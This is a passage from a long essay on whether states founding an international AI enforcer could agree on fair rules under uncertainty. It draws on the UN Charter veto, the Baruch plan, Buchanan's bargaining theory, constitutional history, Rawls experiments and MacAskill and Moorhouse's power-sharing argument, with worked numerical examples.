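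*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the worry about forecasts. In its model, which has not been peer reviewed, two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hurts both. If the states are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, and neither fears the catastrophe enough, they race, the front-runner because it is confident of winning and the laggard because it is desperate. With moderate uncertainty, neither can be sure of winning, and pausing is in their interest in more situations.

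In this model, states that are uncertain about the technology choose whether to pause, so it offers little direct evidence on whether they would write fair rules. Its main result is that a state will want a pause for selfish reasons once it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. The founders might therefore find it easier to agree if forecasts made the danger clearer, and harder if forecasts made it clearer who would win.

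### Two foundings by states that knew their positions

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted most of a charter for the United Nations in 1944. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting rule for the Security Council at Yalta in February 1945. When fifty states met in San Francisco that April to complete the Charter, the draft already gave permanent seats and a veto to the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and France, so the delegates knew which states the rule would favour.

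The smaller states objected. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led an attempt to remove the veto from decisions about settling disputes peacefully, while keeping it for decisions to use force. The great powers answered that without the veto there would be no organisation. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegates to show them what they would be doing if they rejected the veto. Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with many abstentions, and all fifty states later signed the Charter.

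The great powers had reasons to want a veto besides privilege. An organisation that tried to use force against one of them might start a world war, and the Senate might well have rejected a Charter without a veto. Some smaller states probably found these arguments convincing. But neither danger explains very well why a permanent member should be able to block a peaceful recommendation about a quarrel between two other countries, which is the power Evatt wanted to remove.

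The smaller states did get a promise that the General Assembly would consider holding a conference to review the Charter after ten years. No such conference has met. The Charter also has no clause for ending it, as Finke points out, so the states that accepted the veto in 1945 had no fixed date on which they could bargain again.

In 1946 the United States proposed something much closer to a world enforcer. That March, a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines to the plants that make material for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and would still have plants of their own.

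Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the controls were working.

Both sides knew where they stood. The United States had the only atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had none, was secretly building one and could expect to be outvoted in the new authority. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to let in inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin at the other end, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing ones within three months. Both proposals were in general terms, and each suited the country that made it. (The later treaty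 against the spread of nuclear weapons used a cut-off date to separate the states that could keep them from those that could not.)

In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, did not adopt the report. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

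The difference in outside options partly explains why one founding succeeded and the other failed. In 1945 a small country could have a United Nations in which the great powers held a veto, or no United Nations. In 1946 the Soviet Union could refuse Baruch's terms and expect to have its own bomb before long. It also suspected the Americans of trying to make their nuclear monopoly permanent, though the Americans thought they were offering to give it up. Buchanan and Tullock would have predicted much the same reaction to an offer from the dominant side.

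The lack of a veil may not fully explain the failure, since Stalin may have been unwilling to accept foreign inspectors on any terms. But the Americans could have taken more seriously their uncertainty about how soon the Soviets would catch up. Leslie Groves, the general who had run their bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, while several scientists expected it to take about five. A government that believed the scientists would have had a stronger reason to offer terms it could have accepted in the Soviets' position.

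### How unequal parties can still agree

In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) set out to explain how people who know they are unequal could agree on rules. He said this departed from his book with Tullock, in which people were too uncertain about their future positions to bargain as unequals.

Buchanan starts with two people who have no law. Each produces some goods, guards them, and steals from the other if that pays. Eventually neither can do better by changing how he divides his effort, and this determines what each can expect without an agreement. In Buchanan's example, one person ends up with 10 and the other with 2. Both are wasting effort on attack and defence, so disarming raises what they end up with to 15 and 7. The stronger person doesn't have to be uncertain about his position, or even kind, to agree to this. Two states in an AI race could reach a deal in the same way,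 with the 10 and the 2 replaced by what each expects from the race.

Some people will want compensation before they join. A man who lives better by stealing than he could by working will not agree to respect property unless the others give him something first. Political rules can be part of the compensation. Buchanan gives the example of someone with a low income who signs because the constitution will fund public services through progressive taxes. A state that is behind in AI might similarly ask for access to exempted systems, or for more votes than its computing power would earn it.

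This account does not ensure that the terms are fair. If one person is much stronger, Buchanan writes, the weaker may agree to something like slavery in return for a little more than bare subsistence, because both then avoid having to fight. He included this case to make his theory fully general. The case is also a good reason not to infer much from an agreement when one side would have done terribly without it.

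A shared fear of AI would make agreement easier, but it need not make the terms fairer. Suppose two states have an 80% and a 20% chance of winning a race if it avoids catastrophe. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If both states value a catastrophe at −1, the race is worth 0.53 to the leader and 0.02 to the follower. If both value it at −4, the race is worth 0.08 to the leader and −0.43 to the follower. The difference between them is 0.51 in both cases.

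Suppose that an agreement not to race is worth 1 in total, and the states split equally whatever they gain over racing. The leader gets 0.755 and the follower 0.245 in both cases, because the extra fear makes the race worse for both by the same amount. But if only the follower puts the cost at 4, the leader gets 0.98 and the follower 0.02. These numbers are invented apart from the 15%, but the example suggests that the more frightened founder will get worse terms, so each founder has a reason to hide how worried it is.

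Terms that reflect the parties' strength also go out of date. Buchanan supposes that after the two people have agreed on 15 and 7, their strengths change, and each would now get 6 without an agreement. The weaker party's gain from the agreement has fallen from 5 to 1, so it has much less to lose by breaking it. Buchanan thinks the other party may see the danger and accept a new division, such as 13 and 9. This seems reasonable if the other party realises that it has lost its advantage. A government that still believes it is ahead, or that can veto any change, may prefer to keep its 15. Britain and France have kept their vetoes since 1945 although their relative power has shrunk a great deal.

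People who inherit an agreement may also feel less bound by it than those who made it. Buchanan imagines that violations rise from 0.001% to 0.01% of all behaviour when sons take over from fathers, with no change in enforcement spending. The community then has to spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. An enforcer might face this problem sooner, since governments change every few years and the balance of power in AI could shift just as fast.

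Even when the terms are up to date, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Buchanan thinks two parties may both keep the agreement because each knows the other would retaliate. In a large group, each member assumes its own cheating won't affect what the others do, so the agreement needs an enforcer.

Even between two sides, an agreement's stability depends heavily on how far ahead a cheat could get before the other side responded. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an AI agreement between two blocs is more stable if breaking it first adds little to a bloc's chance of winning the race, and if the agreement greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, since a bloc that restarts the race also exposes itself to that risk again. Founders might differ a lot in how quickly they could restart, and a founder with many idle data centres would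 need the closest monitoring.

Buchanan wanted the enforcer to come from outside the group. In a later chapter, *The Paradox of “Being Governed”*, he writes that the ideal would be a robot that could only follow its instructions, and he compares the alternative to a baseball game in which the catcher has to be the umpire. States have no outsider they could hire. The founders of a world enforcer would supply its money, its inspectors and most of its force, so the strongest states would do much of the enforcing while also being subject to it.

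In a version with three parties, who have 15, 7 and 7, Buchanan expects the enforcer to become reluctant to punish violations once all three would get 6 without an agreement. The agreement would then fail gradually. An enforcer that depended on the party with 15 might instead keep protecting it for too long, and the other two would have to accept the old terms or leave.

Countries that had no part in the founding would have the least reason to comply. In Buchanan's account, people who never agreed to the rules can come to see the enforcer as simply repressive, and then they obey only because they expect to be caught and punished if they don't. A world enforcer could perhaps tolerate this attitude in a country with very few chips, but the attitude would be much more dangerous in a country with enough computing power to start its own race.

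## How real constitution-makers and test subjects have chosen

Historians know how much land, how many slaves and how much government debt were owned by many of the 55 delegates who wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. If Buchanan and Tullock were right about how uncertain founders choose, a delegate's property should be a poor predictor of his votes.

### Interests at Philadelphia

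The historian Charles Beard argued in 1913 that the delegates' personal interests shaped both the drafting and the ratification of the Constitution. Several of them held government bonds, which the existing Congress could not afford to pay but a new government with the power to tax could. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, scholars generally accepted Beard's view until the 1950s, when much evidence against it appeared. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts refused to sign the Constitution even though he was one of the largest bondholders at the convention.

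In *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*, McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1984) offered what they called the first rigorous statistical test and a quantitative rehabilitation of Beard. *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (McGuire and Ohsfeldt, 1986) added an explicit model of how delegates decide and new data on their constituents' economic interests and ideology. Because this method accounts for several influences on a vote at once, one can ask, for instance, whether a slaveholder was more likely to oppose a strong central government than an otherwise similar delegate who owned no slaves.

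The data are a bigger weakness than the method, because the convention's official journal recorded votes by state and scholars have to reconstruct how each delegate voted from notes and speeches. Pope and Treier write in *Voting for a founding* that earlier work mostly used either individual positions on a few key votes or state positions on many more. They combined both kinds of evidence for the first two months. Even with perfect records, it would be hard to tell whether delegates voted from interest or from theory, because the two overlap. A merchant who voted for national control of trade would probably have profited from it, but he may also have believed that it would make the country richer.

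The political scientists Calvin Jillson and Cecil Eubanks suggested in 1984 that the answer depends on what the delegates were discussing. The delegates divided mainly according to their ideas when they discussed the general form of the government, and according to the interests of their states and regions when they turned to representation, slavery and trade. This roughly fits Brennan and Buchanan's argument about generality, since it is harder to work out who gains from having two legislative chambers than who gains from counting slaves towards a state's seats.

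At least once, a delegate used the veil argument himself. In July, Gerry proposed that future western states should never have more representatives in total than the original states. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that the delegates were providing for their grandchildren, who were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. The convention rejected Gerry's proposal by five states to four, with one divided. But Sherman's own state voted for it, and some of the southern states that voted against it expected the West to side with them. Those expectations may have influenced the vote more than Sherman's argument did.

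The political scientist Cristine de Clercy studied the finished text instead of the votes. She regards the American founding as a "best case" for the theory because the drafters faced such deep uncertainty. In 2015 she concluded that the Constitution clearly reflects the general interest more than the drafters' private interests.

Her conclusion can be true even if McGuire and Ohsfeldt are right about the votes. Delegates with opposed interests can block each other's favourite clauses, so the clauses that survive may be mostly general. But some partisan clauses did survive. One barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the Constitution protected it from amendment until then. Everybody at the convention knew that South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on it. Congress banned these imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could.

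Bryan Caplan took a much harsher view than de Clercy, claiming on Econlib (2010) that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. The US Senate, where every state has two seats, is a good example. Delaware's delegates knew in 1787 that theirs was a small state, and no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. Wyoming, with under 600,000 people, therefore still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million.

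Caplan proposed to test his claim on Magna Carta, the list of concessions that English barons forced from King John in 1215. One reader objected, it seems rightly, that the barons were more or less threatening the king's life, so the document would favour Caplan's theory from the start. It is also hard to say whether "most" is correct even for the US Constitution, because it depends on how one counts. Many clauses, such as the bans on titles of nobility and on retroactive criminal laws, don't favour any obvious group. The provisions that set up the Senate take up only a few lines but matter more than most of those clauses.

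### Can a text reveal its authors' uncertainty?

Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob, two political scientists, tried to do this kind of counting systematically. De Clercy's study was one of nine in a book they edited in 2015, and all nine used the same method. Coders classified the power relations in each constitution, meaning who may do what to whom. Imbeau and Jacob speak of a veil of ignorance, but they mean the real uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock described. They used the coders' results to measure how opaque this veil had been for the drafters of 16 constitutions, and tested the measures with a regression analysis.

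One of their hypotheses links negative wording to uncertainty, presumably because someone who doesn't know who will hold power would rather write "Congress shall make no law" than "Congress shall have power". This is plausible, but the clause that protected the slave trade is also negative, since it says what Congress may not do. It also never uses the word "slave". A coder who applied the hypothesis mechanically would count one of the most partisan clauses in the Constitution as a sign that the framers were uncertain.

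Some of the results still look sensible. For Italy's constitution of 1948, Emma Galli and Veronica Grembi found signs of much more uncertainty about regional government than about national or local government, which fits the history. While the Christian Democrats feared that the left might win national power, they favoured strong regions and the Communists opposed them. Once the Christian Democrats had won the 1948 election, each party knew its position and changed its mind about the rule. The Christian Democrats put off creating most of the regions until 1970, while the Communists demanded them.

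The Canadian study covered 39 constitutional texts. It found more uncertainty when economic growth was low and less as the years passed after the founding. Imbeau and his co-author Thomas Eboutou thought that drafters become less uncertain as they gain experience of living together. That may be right, but legal writing has also changed since the 1860s, and a measure based on wording could reflect that change instead.

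The evidence from Greece supports the theory less. George Tridimas examined the constitutional texts in force between 1952 and 2008 and found a steady rise in the kinds of power relations that the method associates with less uncertainty. He concluded that there is "less than solid support" for the idea that disinterested Greek framers chose behind a veil. The political history also casts doubt on that idea. The constitution of 1975 gave the president considerable powers, and many people expected Konstantinos Karamanlis, the prime minister whose party dominated parliament, to take the office later, as he did in 1980. His opponents removed most of those powers in 1986, the year after he left office.

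Estonia seems a more promising case. When its sixty-member Constitutional Assembly began work in September 1991, the country had been independent again for only a few weeks and was moving from one party to many, from a planned economy to markets, and from arbitrary government to the rule of law. Ringa Raudla chose it as a test for these reasons. The members could hardly have known which parties would exist in five years. But many expected Arnold Rüütel, the popular head of the old legislature, to win any direct presidential election, and their argument about the president's powers was partly an argument about him. They settled on a weak president whom parliament would normally elect. In 1992, as a one-time exception, the public voted first. Rüütel came first without a majority, and parliament then chose his rival, Lennart Meri. The case shows that founders can be uncertain about most of the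 future and still write a clause with a particular expected outcome in mind.

In Chad and Cameroon, the presidents controlled the drafting and were fairly confident of the outcome. Eboutou therefore regards these constitutions as in-period choices in constitutional form. The coding method should detect this if it works, but he mainly found two faults in it. It has no measure of error, so nobody can tell whether a difference between two scores means anything, and the amount of negative wording also depends on how lawyers like to write. The two constitutions of 1996 show a further difficulty, which is that a president can accept a strict rule if he expects to be able to change it later. Each constitution limited the president to two terms, which looks like a rule that a cautious founder would want, but Chad removed its limit in 2005 and Cameroon in 2008, with the same presidents still in office.

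Agnes Strauss ran into the most general problem when she studied West Germany. American, British and French officials intervened regularly while the Germans were drafting the Basic Law of 1949, so she could not easily tell which features of the text reflected a veil and which reflected a compromise between parties who could each block the result. The same doubt applies to nearly every constitution, because ten uncertain founders might sign the same document as ten who were perfectly informed but evenly matched. A text can therefore give some evidence of what its drafters wanted, but probably not of how much they knew. Records of the negotiations are better evidence, particularly when they show someone changing sides after an election.

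The book also contains a survey of the field, Voigt's *Veilonomics* (2015), which is far more critical than most of the case studies. Voigt asks whether the veil has helped anyone find rules that a large group could accept unanimously, and whether thicker veils go with more redistribution. He concludes that the field's central conjectures are unsatisfactory in theory and that both experiments and observation refute them.

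Müller's model makes the theoretical part of this verdict easy to accept, since its uncertain players may choose a discriminatory rule while its informed players choose a fair one. The part about observation seems too strong. The constitutional record refutes the claim that founders are generally impartial, but in most of these cases no one measured the founders' uncertainty well enough to see what difference it made. A finding that uncertain people don't redistribute much would count against Rawls more than against Buchanan and Tullock, who mainly expected such people to reject partisan and wasteful rules.

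### Courts as insurance

A narrower version of the theory has done better. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued that politicians create courts that can overrule them because those courts serve as insurance against losing elections. A party that may lose the next election has much more reason than one sure of winning to want a court that can protect it from the winners.

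Suppose an independent court costs a party 30 in each term it governs, because the court strikes down some of its laws, and is worth 50 in each term it spends in opposition. The party should want the court if it expects to govern less than five-eighths of the time. If there are two parties and each expects to govern about half the time, both will want it. A party that expects to govern nine terms out of ten will not. (These figures are invented.)

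South Korea is one of Ginsburg's main cases. In 1987, a few months before a presidential election that nobody could be sure of winning, the military-backed government and the opposition negotiated a new constitution that created a Constitutional Court. Roh Tae-woo, the government's candidate, won in December with only about 37% of the vote, against three serious rivals. The court has since become powerful enough to remove two presidents from office, the second of them Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025. In Taiwan, another of Ginsburg's cases, the ruling party had good reason to expect to keep winning, and the constitutional court gained strength more slowly.

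Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg later tested the idea on 204 countries, using data from 1781 to 2011. Countries were more likely to let courts review the constitutionality of laws when the largest party had only a small lead over the second. This is probably the strongest evidence that uncertainty about one's own position changes the rules politicians choose, because it covers many countries, comes from real decisions with high stakes, and doesn't depend on guessing motives from the wording of a text.

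Mexico offers something close to an experiment, because two dominant parties changed its courts with different prospects of losing power. The party that had governed since 1929 strengthened the Supreme Court in December 1994, when its hold on power was weakening, and let a third of the members of either chamber of Congress challenge laws there. It lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. In September 2024 a new dominant party, Morena, which with its allies had just won very large majorities, amended the constitution so that voters would elect all judges. The first elections took place in June 2025. Morena defended the change as a cure for corruption, and may have been sincere, but a party that expected to be in opposition soon would have had more reason to hesitate.

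The Mexican case also shows that the insurance can lapse. A court stops protecting the losers once the winners have the votes to change it and are confident that they will never need its protection.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, creating a court on paper does not make its judges independent. Maria Popova compared Russia and Ukraine and found that closer political competition made Ukrainian politicians put more pressure on judges, because a favorable ruling was worth more to them. Second, a party doesn't have to be uncertain to want insurance. South Africa's National Party expected to lose the 1994 election when it negotiated for a strong constitutional court, and it would have wanted one even more if it had been certain of losing. How much a party wants insurance seems to depend on how much time it expects to spend out of power.

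The closest equivalent for an enforcer would be an independent body that hears appeals against inspectors' decisions and refused exemptions. Two laboratories that keep overtaking each other could both want such a body, for the reason Ginsburg gives. A government that expects to direct the inspectors for decades would see mostly drawbacks.

### Choosing before the draw

Experimenters can create a situation that is rare in history, in which a group of people must choose a rule without knowing how it will affect them. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, used this method to test two of Rawls's predictions. He predicted that such people would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

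*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the full series of 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students considered four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. They practised on examples like this one, with four possible income distributions and five income classes. The last column adds a simple average of the five classes.

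| Distribution | Lowest | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| B | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| C | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| D | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

A group that maximises the average income would choose A, one that follows Rawls would choose D, and one that maximises the average with a floor of $13,000 would choose C. Moving from A to C lowers the average by $400 and raises the lowest income by $2,000. Moving from C to D lowers the average by another $3,000 and raises the lowest income by only $1,000.

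Each group then discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. If all five members agreed on a principle, it determined which income distributions could apply to them. Each member then drew an income class at random and received real money based on that class. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked any distribution at random.

Rawls's first prediction, that people would agree unanimously, held for 76 of the 83 groups that needed unanimity. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly stopped the discussion after five minutes. His second prediction, that people would choose to maximise the lowest income, held for only one group out of 81. Ten groups chose to maximise the average income, and roughly three-quarters chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income. One student said he wanted to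 be rich, but without the feeling that other people were hungry.

The preference for a floor hardly changed when Frohlich and Oppenheimer removed every mention of justice from the instructions, or when they presented the payments as losses from a $40 credit. It was also much the same in communist Poland and in the United States under Reagan, although the Polish groups set the floor at about $19,700 on average, much higher than the $10,300 to $11,300 at the North American universities.

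Some groups then worked for their money. When they chose a principle, they knew only that their income would depend on an unspecified task. The task turned out to be correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and the experimenters taxed the better spellers to pay for the income floor. This version is closer to a real founding because the students' positions depended on their own abilities, but they didn't know which abilities would count.

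The chosen rules held up reasonably well once people knew their incomes. In groups that had chosen their own rule, the average member corrected 5.8 mistakes in the first round and 7.0 in the third. In groups where the experimenters had imposed a rule, the average rose only from 5.7 to 6.0. The difference came mostly from the weaker spellers, who received money from the others. Their average rose from 3.7 to 5.4 under a rule they had helped to choose and stayed at about 3 under an imposed one. However, the groups with an imposed rule had not held a discussion either, so Frohlich and Oppenheimer could not tell whether choosing the rule or discussing it made the difference. The students also could not leave and start a rival experiment, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede that students playing for up to $40 over an hour or two may not behave like people making a choice that will shape their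 whole lives.

Later experimenters have mostly confirmed that few people choose Rawls's rule. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang cite two studies in which 13.7% and 9% of subjects did. They suspected that the lowest position in these experiments was not bad enough, so they made it worse. Their subjects chose how to divide money between two players before learning which one they would be. The most productive division gave one player 240 units and the other nothing, and the best equal division gave each of them 80. Both players then did a fiddly task on a computer screen, moving sliders to exact positions. In the harshest version, a player with less than 75 units from the first stage had to do this without seeing the numbers.

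A majority now chose 80 each. When Teng and colleagues reduced the penalty for falling short, more than a third of the subjects still followed Rawls's rule. Self-interest could explain the choice of equal shares. The equal division cost a player 40 on average in the first stage, and each slider task paid 30, so a player who expected to complete at least three more tasks with the numbers than without would gain on average by choosing equality. Subjects uncertain of their position protected the lowest one when landing there would have deprived them of the means to earn anything later. Founders of an enforcer might similarly tolerate large inequalities in votes or computing power but insist that no member lose the ability to catch up.

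Teng and colleagues report two other results relevant to Voigt's verdict. Herne and Suojanen (2004) made it very costly for a group to fail to reach a unanimous agreement. About 60% of the subjects who knew their positions then followed Rawls's rule, while few of those behind the veil did. This result supports Voigt's scepticism. It resembles Müller's, perhaps for a similar reason, since a person who knows that he is at the bottom, and whose consent everybody needs, can hold out for a better deal. But in a 2019 experiment by Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt himself, demand for redistribution was higher when subjects had partial or no information about how productive they would be than when they had full information. The evidence against the conjecture about thicker veils therefore looks weaker than it did in 2015.

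### Imagining the veil

Founders who know their positions might still try to reason as if they did not. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on this kind of reasoning, with over 6,000 participants. Some participants first considered a problem as though they did not know which of the affected people they would be, and then made an ordinary moral choice. They were more likely than those who had not done the exercise to choose what helped the most people in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real decision about which of two charities should receive a donation. Huang and colleagues tested other explanations and concluded that simply taking someone else's perspective, or thinking about probabilities, would not account for the effect.

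In a follow-up, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked American participants during the COVID-19 pandemic who should get a scarce ventilator, a question in which people had an obvious stake. Older participants opposed favouring the young, but came to support it when asked which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were young or old. The first study had 414 participants, and a second with 1,276 found the same.

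This suggests that Brennan and Buchanan were too quick to doubt that people can reason as if they had forgotten who they are. But nobody in the ventilator studies actually had to give up a ventilator. The participants also answered only for themselves, whereas a delegate who did the exercise sincerely would still have to explain the result to her government.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 people in all, run by researchers who mostly worked at the AI company DeepMind. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, some from rich fields and some from poor ones, with help from an AI assistant. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields, or help the worst-off. Some participants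 knew their own field when they chose, while others really did not know and learned it only afterwards.

In four of the five studies, people who did not know their field were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds ratio was 2.6, which would raise a 40% share to about 63%. The effect did not appear in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only charts of the results. People may need to see in words what a rule is for before uncertainty makes them think about fairness. That would matter in a treaty where the important choices are in technical annexes.

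Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In the first study, these mentions accounted for about 51% of the variation in what people behind the veil chose, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. If so, it works differently from how Buchanan and Tullock supposed, since their argument relied on self-interest. The evidence for the fairness explanation is not very strong, however. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair. People behind the veil also favoured the worst-off in the fourth study, where they knew that the other players were computer programs, which are hard to treat unfairly.

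The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants had chosen to help the worst-off, had benefited from it, and would now do better under the principle of maximising the harvest. In the second study, 66% of them kept their original choice if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their field. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because many in the second group had probably chosen the principle only because it benefited them. Most of those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now had a reason to switch did so, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

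The experiments were an easier test of the veil than a founding would be. Each participant decided alone and anonymously between two principles. The other "humans" in the group were always programs, although in most of the studies the participants didn't know this. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping their original choice. Even so, about a third of those who had chosen behind the veil switched principles for a hypothetical bonus of at most £1.50.

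## Agreeing before it is known who will lead

Nobody yet knows which country or company, if any, will hold the most power once AI is far more capable than people. This uncertainty may be the only veil that founders would have without anyone designing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that some agreements are possible only while the uncertainty lasts. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and think that some decisions made in that time will be hard to reverse.

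MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is an agreement in which the United States and China each commit to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they win the race to superintelligence. They argue that both should want this because a guarantee of 20% of future power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. They make a similar point about power within a country. Almost every American might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but people who come to expect great power from AI will resist limits on it. This is a veil of uncertainty, though MacAskill and Moorhouse call it a veil of ignorance.

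### A sure share or a chance of everything

The claim about the 20% depends on how fast extra power loses its value. Suppose two rivals race for a winner-take-all prize of 1, and each values a share at its square root. A sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. The rival with that chance should settle for as little as a sure 4%, because √0.04 = 0.2.

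Now suppose the leader wins with probability p. Racing is worth p to the leader and a share is worth its square root, so the leader accepts any share of at least p². The follower wins with probability 1 − p, so it accepts any share of at least (1 − p)². After both receive their minimum, 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p) is left.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share | Follower's minimum share | Left to divide |
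|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |

The rivals therefore don't need to be equally uncertain to agree. Even a leader that is 95% sure of winning gains something by signing, but the terms are very unequal and little is left to bargain over. If the two sides split what is left equally, the leader ends up with p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. A leader with a 70% chance of getting everything would instead get 70% for certain. Such a deal protects both sides from losing everything but leaves them as unequal as before.

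A follower does better by bargaining early. It could get the leader to concede up to 75% of the prize when the race is even, but just under 10% at most once the leader's chance of winning has risen to 95%.

The leader would agree to equal shares only if its chance of winning, p, is below about 71%. It would more readily accept the promise that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, because whoever wins keeps a larger share. If the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%, the leader's expected utility is p√0.8 + (1 − p)√0.2, and it prefers this to an ordinary race if p is below about 81%. If the loser gets only 5%, the leader agrees if p is below about 90%.

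### How much depends on the value of winning

The gain disappears if both rivals value twice the power exactly twice as much. The leader then wants a share of at least p and the follower at least 1 − p. These shares add up to the whole prize, so neither side can gain from a deal. A government that wants domination for its own sake is even harder to satisfy. If it values a share in proportion to the square of the share's size, it will give up a 50% chance of everything only for a guaranteed share of at least about 71%, and two such governments cannot both have that much.

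Rivals might also dislike risk more than the square root implies. Economists measure this dislike on a scale where the straight-line case scores 0 and the square root scores 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that use 1.4. At that level, ending up with nothing is infinitely bad, so this example assumes that the loser of the race keeps 1% and the winner gets 99%. A leader with a 95% chance of winning would then accept a sure 55% instead of about 90%, and about 44% of the prize would be left to divide. But the guidelines are about money, and it is unclear whether governments feel the same way about power.

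Power is also harder to share out than money. A country with 20% of the world's wealth can live comfortably whatever its neighbours own, but if it has only 20% of the world's military strength, a country with the other 80% may be able to overpower it and take back any share it was guaranteed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an argument that doesn't depend on disliking risk. They think cooperation could help the world reach great abundance safely, so that a smaller share of the total would be worth more than either side could expect from competing. Roussel and colleagues assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe leaves nobody with anything, and the leader would otherwise win with probability p, racing gives the leader an expected share of 0.85p and the follower 0.85(1 − p). Even if both sides value power linearly, an agreement can give each of them that much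 and still leave 15% to divide. This gain is the same size whether the race is even or nearly over, so founders who negotiate after it is clear who will lead would still have a reason to agree, as long as they think a race could end in catastrophe.

All these figures depend on the rivals agreeing about p. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each wants 49%, and a deal is barely possible. If each puts its chance at 75%, each wants about 56%, and no deal is possible. Outsiders may be unable to tell who will win while both governments feel confident of winning, and then the uncertainty does not help the negotiators.

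### Climate treaties signed before and after the research

Economists have asked a similar question about climate change: whether countries should sign a treaty before or after research shows who stands to gain from it. Oran Young, a political scientist, borrowed the veil of uncertainty from Brennan and Buchanan and argued that states agree more easily when they do not know how a treaty will distribute the gains. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) supported this view with a model of three countries. In the model, similar countries are more likely to form a coalition, and countries are more alike before anyone knows how climate change will affect each of them. Talks are therefore more likely to succeed if they happen early, and better science can do harm. Models by Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph mostly supported the same conclusion.

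Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) try to explain this odd result in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*. In their model, each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then choose their emissions cuts together, and the outsiders choose their own. Every country benefits from the others' cuts, so each is tempted to stay out. Finus and Pintassilgo compare countries that learn the facts before deciding whether to join, only after joining, or never.

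Learning has three effects in the model. It helps countries choose the right level of cuts. It also changes how members and outsiders react to each other, which can be harmful. And if countries learn the facts before they join, the ones that would gain least may stay away.

The last effect is the one that matters for the veil. In an invented example, three countries would gain 30 in total from a treaty, and each could get 7 by staying out while the other two made cuts. Before the research, each expects 10 from joining, so all three join. They then learn from the research that joining would give them 16, 9 and 5, and the third country leaves. But the first could pay it 3 to stay, and all three would again be better off inside. Such payments can keep every country in a treaty whenever the members' total gain, here 30, is at least as large as the sum of what each could get by leaving, here 21.

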